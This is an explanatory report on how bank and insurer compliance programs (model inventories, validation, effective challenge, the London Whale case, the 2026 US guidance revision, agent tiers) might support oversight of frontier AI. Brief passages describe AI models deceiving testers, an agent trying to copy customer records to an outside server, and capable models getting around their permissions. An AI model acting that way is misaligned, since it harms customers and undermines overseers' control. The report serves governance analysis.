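# Enterprise AI compliance programs and the oversight of frontier AI risk

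## What enterprise AI compliance programs are and what frontier oversight needs

An enterprise AI compliance program is the set of policies, staff, committees and records a company uses to govern its own use of artificial intelligence. An enterprise here is a company, such as a bank, insurer or hospital group, that uses AI but does not itself build the most capable models. Banks started early because they have long relied on statistical models for lending and trading, and US regulators issued guidance on the risks of such models in 2011. The programs now have to deal with chatbots and with AI agents, which take actions through software tools over many steps with limited human direction. Many of these products run on models from the few companies whose systems could do the most harm. People disagree about whether controls like those used by banks can help oversee those systems.

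### The parts of a program

Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) describes the bank's program in some detail. The Australian lender, which has about 16 million customers, classes AI as a "material risk type", so its board sets a limit on how much AI risk to accept each year, as it does for its other material risks.

An inventory lists the models a firm has in operation, what each is used to decide, and who is responsible for it. Sanjay Malhotra, governor of India's central bank, told banks in 2026 to keep a complete one, according to The Asian Banker's *CBA quantifies AI benefits, RBI pushes banks to inventory AI models*. In validation, people who did not build a model check that it is sound and fit for its intended use. At Commonwealth Bank, a colleague independent of the developer reviews each model before deployment, and the form of the review depends on the model's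 risk rating. A governance officer writes the AI policy and questions the riskier proposals, though at Commonwealth Bank an AI Risk Committee does most of this work. An audit checks whether everyone else did what the policy requires, and the bank uses both internal and external auditors. The incident procedure requires staff to record, assess and resolve failures, including those that involve AI, and to look for their root causes.

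A certificate is an outside body's confirmation that a firm's policies, roles and reviews meet a published standard. Axis Bank in India received one in January 2026 for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, after an audit of its governance, risk management and project practices (BSI, *Axis Bank is first FS institution globally to receive AI certification*, 2026). Bank Central Asia followed within weeks (SGS, *Consumer Bank Becomes First in Indonesia to Receive ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, 2026). Both announcements come from the companies that issued the certificates.

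Commonwealth Bank's account covers only the AI systems that the bank develops, buys and deploys. It leaves out employees' own use of AI and the assistants they create for internal work. That is a sizeable omission because the bank has rolled out ChatGPT Enterprise to its staff, and an assistant that an employee builds can become an agent once someone connects it to tools.

### Building a model and using one

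A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Commonwealth Bank has partnerships with both. Frontier risk means severe harm that frontier models could cause or enable. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) groups the catastrophic cases in the usual way: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber capabilities; and autonomous behavior, which includes loss of human control.

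Developers and users can limit such harm in different ways. The developer chooses what goes into training, which abilities to test for, which safeguards to add and who gets access. The user chooses tasks, data and permissions. A bank can keep a model away from its payment system, but it cannot remove information about pathogens from the model, and a person who wants that information will not go through the bank to get it.

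Experts also hold developers highly responsible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how responsible different actors are for addressing each of 24 AI risks. Developers of general-purpose models received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all of them. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored as high on most. The question combined obligation, capability and causal influence, so the ratings show whom experts expect to act but do not measure where harm begins.

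Customers' compliance programs also cannot cover a model before customers have access to it. Frontier companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that recent high-profile incidents involved models their developers had not yet released to the public. They also cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of the task while a person supervised and approved the result. Lawmakers have begun to respond. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require reports to regulators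 on internal use, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

Users still contribute some frontier risk. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses improvements in ability that come from outside the model, such as from a new scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions). A firm that connects a released model to its own systems may bring out an ability that the developer never tested.

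Most people who do AI compliance are employed by companies that use AI, if only because those companies far outnumber frontier developers. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. Of their organizations, 77 percent were working on AI governance, and half of AI governance professionals sat in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. These figures have probably changed since. Specialists are much scarcer. The research firm Evident found 249 employees with responsible-AI duties across 50 large banks in 2024, according to The Financial Revolutionist's *5 takeaways from Evident's Responsible AI Report*. That is about six at each of the 41 banks that had any. Commonwealth Bank counts 8,700 participants in its AI risk training, but that is a count of people who took a course, not of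 specialists.

Frontier developers often lack functions that are standard at large banks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives twelve AI providers a median score of 20 percent on risk governance. No provider had a central function to coordinate all its AI risk management. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive risk officer.

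### The four elements of capacity

Capacity here means the four things oversight needs: trained people, working methods, information about failures, and authority to stop a system. A firm can have some of these without the others. For example, a validation team may have the people and methods to find a serious flaw but no authority to block the model, so the firm deploys it anyway.

Frontier oversight needs, among other trained people, testers who can find out whether a model is able to break into a defended network, give real help with a biological weapon, or deceive the people testing it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes how developers commission some of this work from outside specialists such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. A bank's validators also question the developer's account of a model, but they focus on its intended uses. The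 independent review team at JPMorgan Chase considers whether a model suits the specific purposes for which the bank will use it, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Management's discussion and analysis* for 2025. Testers of dangerous capabilities have no such list of purposes and look for abilities that nobody requested.

Monitoring AI agents as they work is a good test of compliance methods. A validator can check a credit model by comparing thousands of its scores with what borrowers later did. A purchasing agent reads documents, queries databases, writes to suppliers and places orders, and the sequence may cause harm even if each step looks harmless. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, reviewed 24 papers and standards on such systems. They found that ISO 42001 and the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, define obligations but do not specify where in a running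 system a person or program checks an action and can block it.

The review's remedy is to ask of every rule whether the system can observe the event before or as it happens, whether the rule is precise enough for software to apply, whether intervention can come early enough to help, and whether records can later prove what happened. A spending limit for the purchasing agent would pass all four tests. An instruction to treat suppliers fairly fails the second, so a person has to judge it. The review contains no new experiments, and the effect of sorting rules this way on accident rates has not yet been measured.

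Information about failures has to include near misses, events in which harm almost happened. Suppose an agent at a bank tries to copy customer records to an outside server and a permission setting blocks it. Since no customer has lost anything, the bank may not log an incident. But the model may run in thousands of other firms, and both they and the developer have good reason to want to know. Commonwealth Bank's incident procedure focuses on finding root causes and, where needed, compensating customers. For frontier oversight, the bank would also have to share the report outside the company.

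Authority means that someone can halt a deployment and that others will obey. At JPMorgan Chase the review team must approve new models before use. The policy allows exceptions, and for those the team can impose conditions, such as a limit on trading, while the review is pending. Elsewhere the power may be weaker. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance products to banks and so has an interest in finding gaps, surveyed 230 US banking professionals for its *US Banking AI Risk and Governance Index*, from community banks to institutions above $50 billion. It reported that over 70 percent of institutions were least prepared in regulatory reporting and in the ability to switch a model off. Even a bank that has this ability can stop only its own deployment. Only the developer, or a government with power over the developer, can stop a frontier model everywhere. Bodkin and colleagues propose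 a check at that level, in which independent auditors would question the staff responsible for a piece of research, and work on it would stop if the staff could not explain it without AI help.

### Three routes to frontier oversight

Enterprise compliance programs could affect frontier risk by overseeing the AI agents a firm deploys, by supplying people and methods to those who oversee frontier developers, or by influencing those developers through the market.

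Overseeing a firm's own agents is the most direct of these. A bank that inventories its agents, limits their permissions and monitors what they do reduces the harm they can cause, and gains experience with failures that developers may not see in the laboratory. These measures do nothing about models that developers have not yet released, or about other people who misuse the same model.

Enterprise compliance programs could contribute more by supplying people and methods, since developers, their auditors and regulators all need staff who know how to challenge a model, and procedures for doing it. Some borrowing has already happened. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both hold ISO 42001 certificates that cover model development as well as products. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a more ambitious transfer, an equivalent for AI developers of Basel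 III, the international rules under which a bank with riskier assets must hold more capital. Its buffers would be computing power at risk, hours of adversarial testing, and a score for how robustly a model keeps to its intended goals. Faster growth in capability would automatically trigger stronger safeguards. The analogy is weakest in measurement, because a bank can look up how often past borrowers defaulted, but there is no comparable record behind a score for the robustness of a model's goals.

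Influence through the market depends on contracts and prices. A large customer can ask a developer for test results, incident notices or a right to audit, and can take its business elsewhere if the developer refuses. An insurer can charge more to cover a model whose developer will not answer its questions. This is the only route by which an enterprise might change a model before release, and its strength depends on whether the developer believes the customer would leave.

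### The two theses

The favorable view is that frontier oversight can draw on the capacity these programs have built. Companies already pay people to question models, record what went wrong and say no, and extending that practice to new systems is easier than inventing it during an emergency. The opposing view is that the programs make frontier oversight worse than it would be without them, because they absorb the available talent and attention and entrench methods that do not work on agents and frontier models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* contains both ideas, that governance of organizations can build internal capacity for managing risk and that it can also decay into "formalistic compliance".

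The argument about talent is that compliance programs and frontier oversight draw on the same scarce people. Among the respondents of Sentinella and colleagues, 23.5 percent said that finding qualified AI professionals was part of the difficulty of delivering AI, and only 10 of 671 expected to need no more governance staff in the next year. A capable person who spends the year filling in impact assessments for a marketing chatbot is unavailable to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks. The loss depends on who that person is. A privacy lawyer who moves into AI governance was probably never going to test models for dangerous capabilities, but a security engineer or an experienced model validator might have, and employers do compete for people like that. The effect on attention is harder to measure, but a board that has just received a compliance certificate may well feel that it has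 dealt with AI.

Bodkin and colleagues observe that the 2026 revision of the US bank guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". They also observe that ISO 42001 auditors check whether management processes exist but don't test whether staff understand the systems. Bank regulators have the most experience with model oversight, so if their guidance excludes agents, a firm has no good reason to expect its old templates to work for them. But the exclusion also counts a little against the contrary thesis, because regulators have at least not applied the old checklist to agents.

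*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) states the thesis most precisely, modeling it as a game between an AI vendor and a customer. The vendor decides how open its product will be to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer buys only if openness reaches a fixed minimum, such as a certification requirement, and then decides how closely to monitor. Regulators can punish only when there is evidence. The vendor does best by exactly meeting the minimum, since more openness costs money and makes detection more likely.

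Lock-in makes things worse by weakening the customer's threat to leave. Suppose a customer with evidence of harm could recover a share δ of its losses. A switching cost of s reduces that share to δ/(1 + s). The customer then gains less from monitoring, so it monitors less. Because the vendor is less likely to be exposed, it spends less on prevention. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance, in which the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

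In their worked example, harm has a probability of 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. With a switching cost of 9 and no independent audits, it falls to 0.37. Cutting the switching cost to 1 lowers it to 0.27, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The inputs are illustrative, so the figures show the direction of the effects but don't measure how common proxy compliance is. The equations also imply that a customer monitors more when more of the harm falls on itself. If a stranger planned a biological attack with the same AI model a bank uses, almost none of the harm would fall on that bank, so on this reasoning even a diligent bank would hardly look for such misuse.

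The same model also includes remedies. Incident reports that reach the regulator add evidence the vendor does not control, and liability tied to outcomes works even where detection is poor. Sufficiently strong independent audit rights raise spending on prevention no matter how locked in the customer is. So the contrary thesis, at least as Burnat and Davidson formalize it, applies to programs whose owners must rely on what the vendor tells them and are locked in to that vendor.

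## How banks and insurers inventory, validate and challenge their models

A bank that builds its own statistical model can check how it works without relying on a vendor, because it has the code, the data and, after a while, the results. US banks learned to check such models under *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced this guidance in April 2026, but banks built most of their present model controls while it was in force.

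### Models, inventories and tiers

The two agencies defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Credit scores qualify, as do forecasts of how many depositors would withdraw their money in a crisis. The inputs can be expert judgment, as long as the output is quantitative. A lawyer's opinion on a contract falls outside the definition, although the agencies wanted banks to control qualitative methods rigorously too.

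A model can cause harm if bad data, bad theory or a coding mistake makes it wrong. A sound model can also cause harm if a bank uses it for the wrong job, for example by applying a mortgage score to small-business loans.

The agencies wanted a firm-wide inventory that also covers models in development and recently retired ones. They suggested recording each model's inputs and outputs, any limits on its use, and the dates of past and planned validation. A variant that needs its own validation gets its own entry, so the length of the list depends partly on how a bank counts its models. Deloitte (2025) surveyed banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and found an average of 58 models at small banks, 132 at medium ones and 365 at large ones. Among the 44 banks in the 2026 edition of Risk.net's *Model Risk* benchmarking, some manage 25 to 74 models, and one very large US bank has between 2,500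 and 4,999. Validators are unlikely to review a model that isn't listed, and a quarter of Deloitte's banks had fewer than 75 percent of their models in a formal inventory.

Most banks sort their model inventories into tiers. In 2011 the agencies asked for more rigor where a model mattered more, though they did not use the word "tier", and banks responded with rankings of three, four or five levels. ProSight (2026), a financial-industry association that surveys model risk teams every year, found that the top tier usually includes models that estimate future loan losses and models that help a bank match its assets to its liabilities.

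### One credit-scoring model through the cycle

Suppose a bank wants to score applicants for personal loans by the chance that they will default within two years.

The developers begin by writing down the model's purpose. They choose past loans to train it on and check whether those borrowers resemble the people who will apply. If the bank has lent mostly to salaried workers and now wants to reach the self-employed, the developers have to record that its data is a poor guide to the new applicants. They test the model on a range of inputs, including extreme ones, to find where the score does badly. They also trace the score's effect on other models, such as the one that sets the bank's reserves for bad loans.

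The lending unit that will use a credit-scoring model owns it. The owner enters the model in the inventory and hands it to validators, who should have no stake in the result. Validators start with conceptual soundness, or whether the design makes sense. They ask why the developers chose some variables and rejected others, and they compare the method with alternatives. They also test how the model responds to small changes in its inputs. If a 1 percent rise in an applicant's income moves the predicted chance of default from 4 to 9 percent, something is probably wrong with the model. When validators find serious flaws, the bank should not use the model until the developers have fixed it, or should use it only under tight limits, such as a low maximum loan size.

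Once lending starts, staff monitor the model. They check that the data feeds are accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They compare the model's scores with a credit bureau's and investigate large gaps, though the bureau's scores may be the wrong ones. They also study overrides, in which a loan officer reverses the model's decision. If applicants accepted against the model's recommendation repay well, the officers are noticing something that the model misses.

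Outcomes analysis compares a model's forecasts with what borrowers did. A score can rank borrowers correctly and still get the level of risk wrong. If a model predicts default rates of 1, 3 and 6 percent for three groups of borrowers and the actual rates are 2, 6 and 12 percent, the ranking is correct but the bank loses twice as much as it planned for.

Statistics help a bank judge whether a model's errors are due to chance. If 2,000 borrowers each have a 4 percent chance of default, the bank should expect 80 defaults. The total should fall between about 63 and 97 in 19 cases out of 20, so a total of 120 needs an explanation. This calculation assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession they don't, so a developer can blame the economy rather than the model. The agencies acknowledged that this kind of comparison, which they called back-testing, often gives no clear answer,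 and they wanted banks to document how they interpreted the results.

Two years is also a long wait, so the bank watches for early signs such as missed first payments. It never learns how the applicants it turned down would have behaved, unless it accepts some of them as an experiment. If results drift outside the bank's limits, the developers recalibrate or rebuild the score and send the new version back to the validators. Before switching, the bank runs both versions side by side and compares them with actual results. The agencies expected a review of every model at least once a year, even if nothing had gone wrong.

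A bank that buys its score from a vendor can do only part of this because it usually cannot see the code. It has to rely more on testing how the score changes when the inputs change, on outside benchmarks and on its own loan results. In ProSight's survey, 88 percent of respondents said their institutions outsourced some part of the model life cycle, and only 2 percent thought vendors did very well or extremely well at explaining the hidden parts of their models.

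### Effective challenge and the three lines of defense

The 2011 guidance centers on effective challenge, which the agencies defined as critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the number of loans has the wrong incentives, and one who cannot follow the mathematics will accept whatever the developers claim. Influence is the hardest to see from outside. The agencies suggested looking for a pattern of cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or how it used one. They did not want to rely on a model's everyday users to challenge it, since users seldom question a result that favors them.

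Banks usually organize these duties as three lines of defense, a phrase the agencies did not use in 2011. The first line is the business that runs the model, such as a lending unit. The second is the risk staff, including the validators, who set limits and should have the authority to restrict a model's use. The third is internal audit. Auditors check that the inventory is complete and that the validators did their work on time and had the skill and standing to criticize the model, but they do not repeat the validation.

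Most banks have the reporting lines this design calls for. In ProSight's survey, 89 percent of model risk teams reported to an independent control group such as risk management. The survey found less evidence that these teams have authority, as only 40 percent of respondents said their institution would pause a model after a severe finding until the problem was fixed.

### The London Whale

In January 2012, nine months after the guidance came out, JPMorgan Chase's Model Review Group approved a new risk model that made a fast-growing portfolio look much safer than it was. The bank later lost at least $6.2 billion. Senator Carl Levin, who led the Senate investigation with John McCain, described what happened in *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter to bank regulators from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

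The Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. Its London traders used some of the money to bet on companies' creditworthiness through derivatives, in positions so large that people called them the whale trades. The office measured risk using value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on one ordinary day. At a 95 percent confidence level, losses should exceed the estimate on about 5 days in 100.

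In mid-2011 the office's head of credit and equity trading asked Patrick Hagan, a senior analyst there, to build a VaR model that would produce lower figures. In December senior managers wanted the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. The trading head proposed to get $7 billion of the reduction by changing models and only $2 billion by changing the office's holdings.

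Then, in January 2012, the office exceeded both its own VaR limit and the limit for the entire bank on four consecutive days. Its staff hurried the new model through approval, saying it would cut the office's VaR by 44 percent. The reviewers approved it with questions still open about how it worked and how the office would implement it. VaR fell by half on the day the model took effect. The traders now had room to buy, and between January and March the portfolio grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion in face value. Under the old model, a portfolio of that size would have broken the limits again.

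The office ran the new model on spreadsheets. Staff typed in trading data by hand, and errors in the data and the formulas made the risk look smaller. The bank withdrew the model in May.

Hagan defended replacing the old model. He told investigators that the bank's losses had not exceeded its VaR figure on any day in the previous year, when a 95 percent model should have produced about a dozen such days. Under ordinary back-testing rules, that counts against the old model because it suggests the model overstated risk. But it isn't evidence that the new model was accurate, and when Senate staff later charted the two together, the old one had given a much more accurate picture.

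Another of the bank's models produced an estimate close to the eventual loss. The model estimated how much a portfolio could lose over a year of severe market stress. By late February, its figure for the office had risen more than 300 percent in under seven weeks, to $6.3 billion. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The head of the bank's quantitative research group defended it and attributed the increase to the $33 billion of new derivatives that the office had added. If the office had taken the figure seriously, it could have avoided the very large trades of late March.

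After the losses, the OCC examined how JPMorgan developed and approved its VaR models and found that the bank was using 40 that its own validation group had disapproved. The office's older VaR model had run for several years without the required internal approval, because the developers never supplied the documents reviewers requested and the reviewers didn't take the matter to senior management. The OCC concluded that the validation group was "not currently able to provide effective challenge" and lacked stature within the firm. It also found that many VaR developers lacked adequate technical skills.

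The measurement side of model risk management worked fairly well in this case, since two of the bank's models produced good warnings in time. The approval side failed in just the way the agencies had described in 2011, when they wrote that challenge without influence may be ineffective.

Judging the method by this case alone would be unfair, because only failures attract Senate investigations. When validators stop a bad model, the bank never takes the loss, so there is nothing to count. Comparing banks is also difficult, because those with the largest validation teams tend to have the most complicated models and could suffer more model losses than other banks even if their validators were excellent. Surveys of model risk teams mostly record activity. In ProSight's survey, 82 percent of respondents said that a periodic review can lead to a new finding, and 68 percent said that reviews sometimes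 trigger a fresh validation. Reviewers evidently do find faults, but these figures don't measure how much money they save.

### How a guidance document created a profession

The OCC issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. The 2011 document covered everything from a model's design to its retirement, along with the duties of the board. Guidance does not have the force of law, but examiners used it to assess banks and criticized those that fell short, as the OCC did at JPMorgan. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

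It required firms to have someone keep a firm-wide inventory, someone who had not built the model validate it and review it every year, and internal auditors who knew enough about modeling to judge the validators. At the bank with at least 2,500 models, reviewing each one yearly means finishing about ten reviews every working day. The Risk Management Association's *Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023) reported a median of two model developers for every validator in 2022, a ratio of reviewers to developers that few other fields match.

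McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* describes model risk management as spreading through banks in three waves. Banks began with the models regulators cared about most, such as those for capital. They then added the models managers use in core banking processes and, in recent years, machine learning and language models.

Model risk teams now appear to be short of staff. In ProSight's survey, respondents at banks of every size said they lacked the staff they needed, and those who wanted to validate more named cost (69 percent) and talent (55 percent) among the obstacles. ProSight's own Model Validation Consortium ran the survey, so it has some interest in that answer. But Risk.net reports much the same from its 44 banks, where model risk managers are taking on more AI work without more resources. Banks may be causing some of the shortage themselves, since they also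 told Risk.net that they review their lower-risk models too often.

### Britain, Canada and American insurers

The method has spread to other countries and to insurance, where regulators have spelled out some things that the US agencies left to banks. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, which has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Its principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the damage when a model falls short. The PRA explicitly expects banks to sort models into tiers by risk, and a named senior manager must be accountable for the whole framework.

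Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions issued the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025 and gave firms until May 2027 to comply. The guideline applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks and covers AI and machine-learning models. A Canadian life insurer will therefore have to inventory and validate its pricing models much as a bank does its credit-scoring models.

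In the United States, the states regulate insurance. Their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, and about half of the states have since issued it in some form. Under the bulletin, each insurer should keep a written program for governing its AI systems, including those it buys, and be ready to show the documents to examiners. The bulletin is mainly meant to prevent harm to customers, such as unfair discrimination in pricing or claims, whereas the bank guidance grew out of concern about banks' own losses. The NAIC has also developed an evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires that examiners can use to ask how many AI systems an insurer runs, how it governs them, which ones carry high risk and what data they use. A group of states began piloting the tool in 2026.

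### The 2026 revision

On April 17, 2026, three US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring and its examiners' handbook on model risk, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin it issued the same day.

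The agencies narrowed the definition of a model to a "complex" quantitative method. They left out simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet that divides an applicant's debts by income, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. They also excluded generative and agentic AI. The credit score in the example is still a model, and JPMorgan's 2012 VaR model would still qualify because it rested on statistical theory. However, the new text omits the 2011 guidance's specific warning about spreadsheets and its request that banks verify that data inputs and code were correct.

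Banks are more likely to validate an AI system if they class it as a model rather than a tool. In ProSight's survey, 87 percent of institutions at least sometimes validated the AI systems they classed as models, while 60 percent did no validation of those they classed as tools. Banks were already reclassifying systems before the revision. The Risk Management Association found that, among respondents with AI or machine-learning tools, the share that listed them in their model inventory fell from 90 percent in 2022 to 66 percent in 2024.

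The agencies now expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank may still find it relevant if it has many complex models or unusual lines of business. The guidance no longer calls for a yearly review at banks of any size, and the timing of validation depends on a model's purpose, how often it changes and practical constraints. In a ProSight survey conducted before the revision, nearly a third of institutions had no regular schedule for validating their lowest-risk models, and ProSight expects that group to grow.

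The agencies still want effective challenge from experts with enough skill, independence and standing to get a model changed, but they no longer state that control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. They also accept that an "urgent business need", which JPMorgan's investment office would have claimed in January 2012, may lead a bank to use a model before validating it, with closer monitoring or limits on its use in the meantime.

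The change with the widest reach is that non-compliance with the new guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. The OCC could therefore still bring its main 2012 finding against JPMorgan, that the bank's VaR model risk management was an "unsafe and unsound banking practice", but it would have to drop the complaint that the bank fell short of supervisory guidance. Examiners could use that milder criticism before any loss had occurred, and validators could cite it when a business line wanted to overrule them. Banks that value their validation teams will keep them, but validators at banks where the team was already weak have lost one of their better arguments.

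The agencies plan to ask for public comment on model risk management, including banks' use of AI, so the text may change again. Most of the banks in Risk.net's study expect supervision to loosen in the United States and tighten in Europe. If they are right, researchers will be able to compare model losses under the two regimes over the next several years. That may be the best available test of validation, though a rough one, because American and European banks differ in many other ways.

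## How these controls work on AI agents

The three US bank regulators said they left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance because both are new and changing fast. The OCC promised at the same time to request public comment, but the request had apparently not appeared by early December 2026.

Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that the exclusion does not relieve banks of the duty to manage the risks, and laws on fair lending and payments apply whatever software a bank uses. The exclusion can also apply to only part of a process. If an agent collects a loan application, chooses which income figure to enter into the bank's credit-scoring model, runs the model and drafts the decision letter, the guidance covers the model but not the agent.

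Other officials have wanted more, and in September 2026 state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). That month, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors, whose members oversee about 79 percent of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The OCC followed in November.

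### The OCC's examiner framework

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin dated November 4, introduced a framework to help the agency's examiners evaluate banks' use of AI in ordinary business such as lending, payments and fraud detection. The title follows an executive order published a month earlier, which made Super Intelligence (SI) the government's name for what federal law had called artificial intelligence. The definition has no minimum level of ability, so it includes old fraud filters. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people, but the framework does not depend on such a system existing.

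The OCC divides the subject into sixteen components and groups them into six pillars. Purpose is what the agent may do. Risk is what happens if its output or action is unfit. Control covers anything that might prevent an unsafe action, from human approval to cybersecurity. Oversight covers who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it. Resilience is the bank's ability to contain a failure and keep operating. Assurance is the evidence that the controls keep working, such as tests and audits.

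Nearly all the components are things banks already manage, such as privacy, vendors and internal audit. The OCC tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk and does not require banks to set a separate limit for it. In April the agencies left AI agents out because of rapid change. In November the OCC dealt with the same problem by writing text it expects to update regularly.

The OCC framework sets no requirements for banks. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as a view of what examiners may consider, and almost every item in the summary is something a bank "may" or "could" do. Careful banks will probably prepare answers anyway, because examiners will have the list. But the framework gives careless banks less to fear than binding rules would, since an examiner who finds an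 untested payment agent has to show that the practice is unsafe or unlawful, and can't just cite a breach of the framework.

### Listing agents

A bank can still keep an inventory, but it has to list something other than models. Suppose a large bank uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and sends the payment. Thousands of other firms use the same language model, so the model's name alone is a poor guide to the risk.

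*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate entry for each deployment. The entry records the model and its version, the software around it, its tools and credentials, where it runs, who owns it and when that setup was in use. A product with read-only access in a test environment gets one entry, and the same product with live payment credentials gets another. Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC. The draft is part of the work of MLCommons, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks and would sponsor the scheme.

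Agents also multiply faster than models. Hsu and colleagues cite a report by the bank BNY that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an internal platform, whereas the largest bank in Risk.net's study has fewer than 5,000 models. No validation team can review agents one at a time at that rate. The proposed answer is to test the platform, whose software would cap each agent's autonomy, offer tools only from an approved list and record what each session could reach. Every agent built on the platform would inherit these controls. This would save a great deal of work, but one flaw in the platform would void the approval of every agent.

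No inventory covers AI tools that staff use without telling anyone. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, challenges banks to account for browser extensions, personal accounts on work devices and consumer tools outside the corporate network. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, point out that "agentic" has no clear definition and advise readers to doubt banks' claims about adoption. Two banks with identical systems could report very different numbers of agents. In the United States, calling a system agentic also affects whether the model guidance applies, which gives a bank some reason to use the label broadly.

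### Ranking agents by risk

Banks have traditionally put a model in a high tier if it supports important decisions. The OCC keeps that criterion and adds how much agency the bank gives the system and how closely people supervise it. It advises against ranking systems by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Under the April guidance, software that follows fixed rules is usually not a model, so an examiner relying only on that guidance would have passed over the riskier system.

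Hsu and colleagues turn similar considerations into five tiers of autonomy, adapted largely from automated driving. Each tier depends on what the agent does and on who takes over when it cannot continue. Applied to the invoice agent, the tiers look like this:

| Tier | What the invoice agent does | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads invoices and suggests what to pay | Nobody needs to, since a clerk makes every payment |
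| T1 | Fills in one payment form each time a clerk asks | The clerk |
| T2 | Matches invoices and prepares payments, and a clerk approves each one | The clerk |
| T3 | Pays routine invoices and passes odd ones to a clerk | The clerk, after a handover |
| T4 | Pays without approval inside limits that software enforces | The system itself, which moves to a tested safe state and informs a person afterwards |

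A separate scale ranks twelve classes of action by how hard they are to undo, from reading data to creating more agents. Releasing funds is irreversible, so on this scale alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read data carries less risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, adapts the formula banks use to estimate credit losses. Banks multiply the chance of default by the share of the loan lost and the amount owed. For an agent, the paper multiplies the chance of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", or how far the harm spreads. This helps explain why permissions matter so much. If the invoice agent has a 0.1 percent chance of paying the wrong account and the average payment is $2,000, the expected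 loss is $2 per payment. If the agent can also edit suppliers' bank details, one wrong edit misdirects every later payment to that supplier, perhaps 50 before anyone notices. With the same chance of error, the expected loss is $100 per edit.

Ignoring a model's sophistication makes sense for losses like these, which depend on permissions, but it makes less sense for frontier risk. A bank puts a drafting assistant with few permissions in a low risk tier only because it assumes the assistant will stay within them, and a more capable model may be better at getting around them. The bank should therefore recheck the permissions when it switches to a much more capable model, even if the assistant's job has not changed.

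### Validating a system that the supplier keeps changing

Validators can still ask why an agent's design makes sense and test the agent without seeing its code, as they do with a vendor's credit-scoring model. But they can no longer assume that the system in use is the same one they approved six months earlier.

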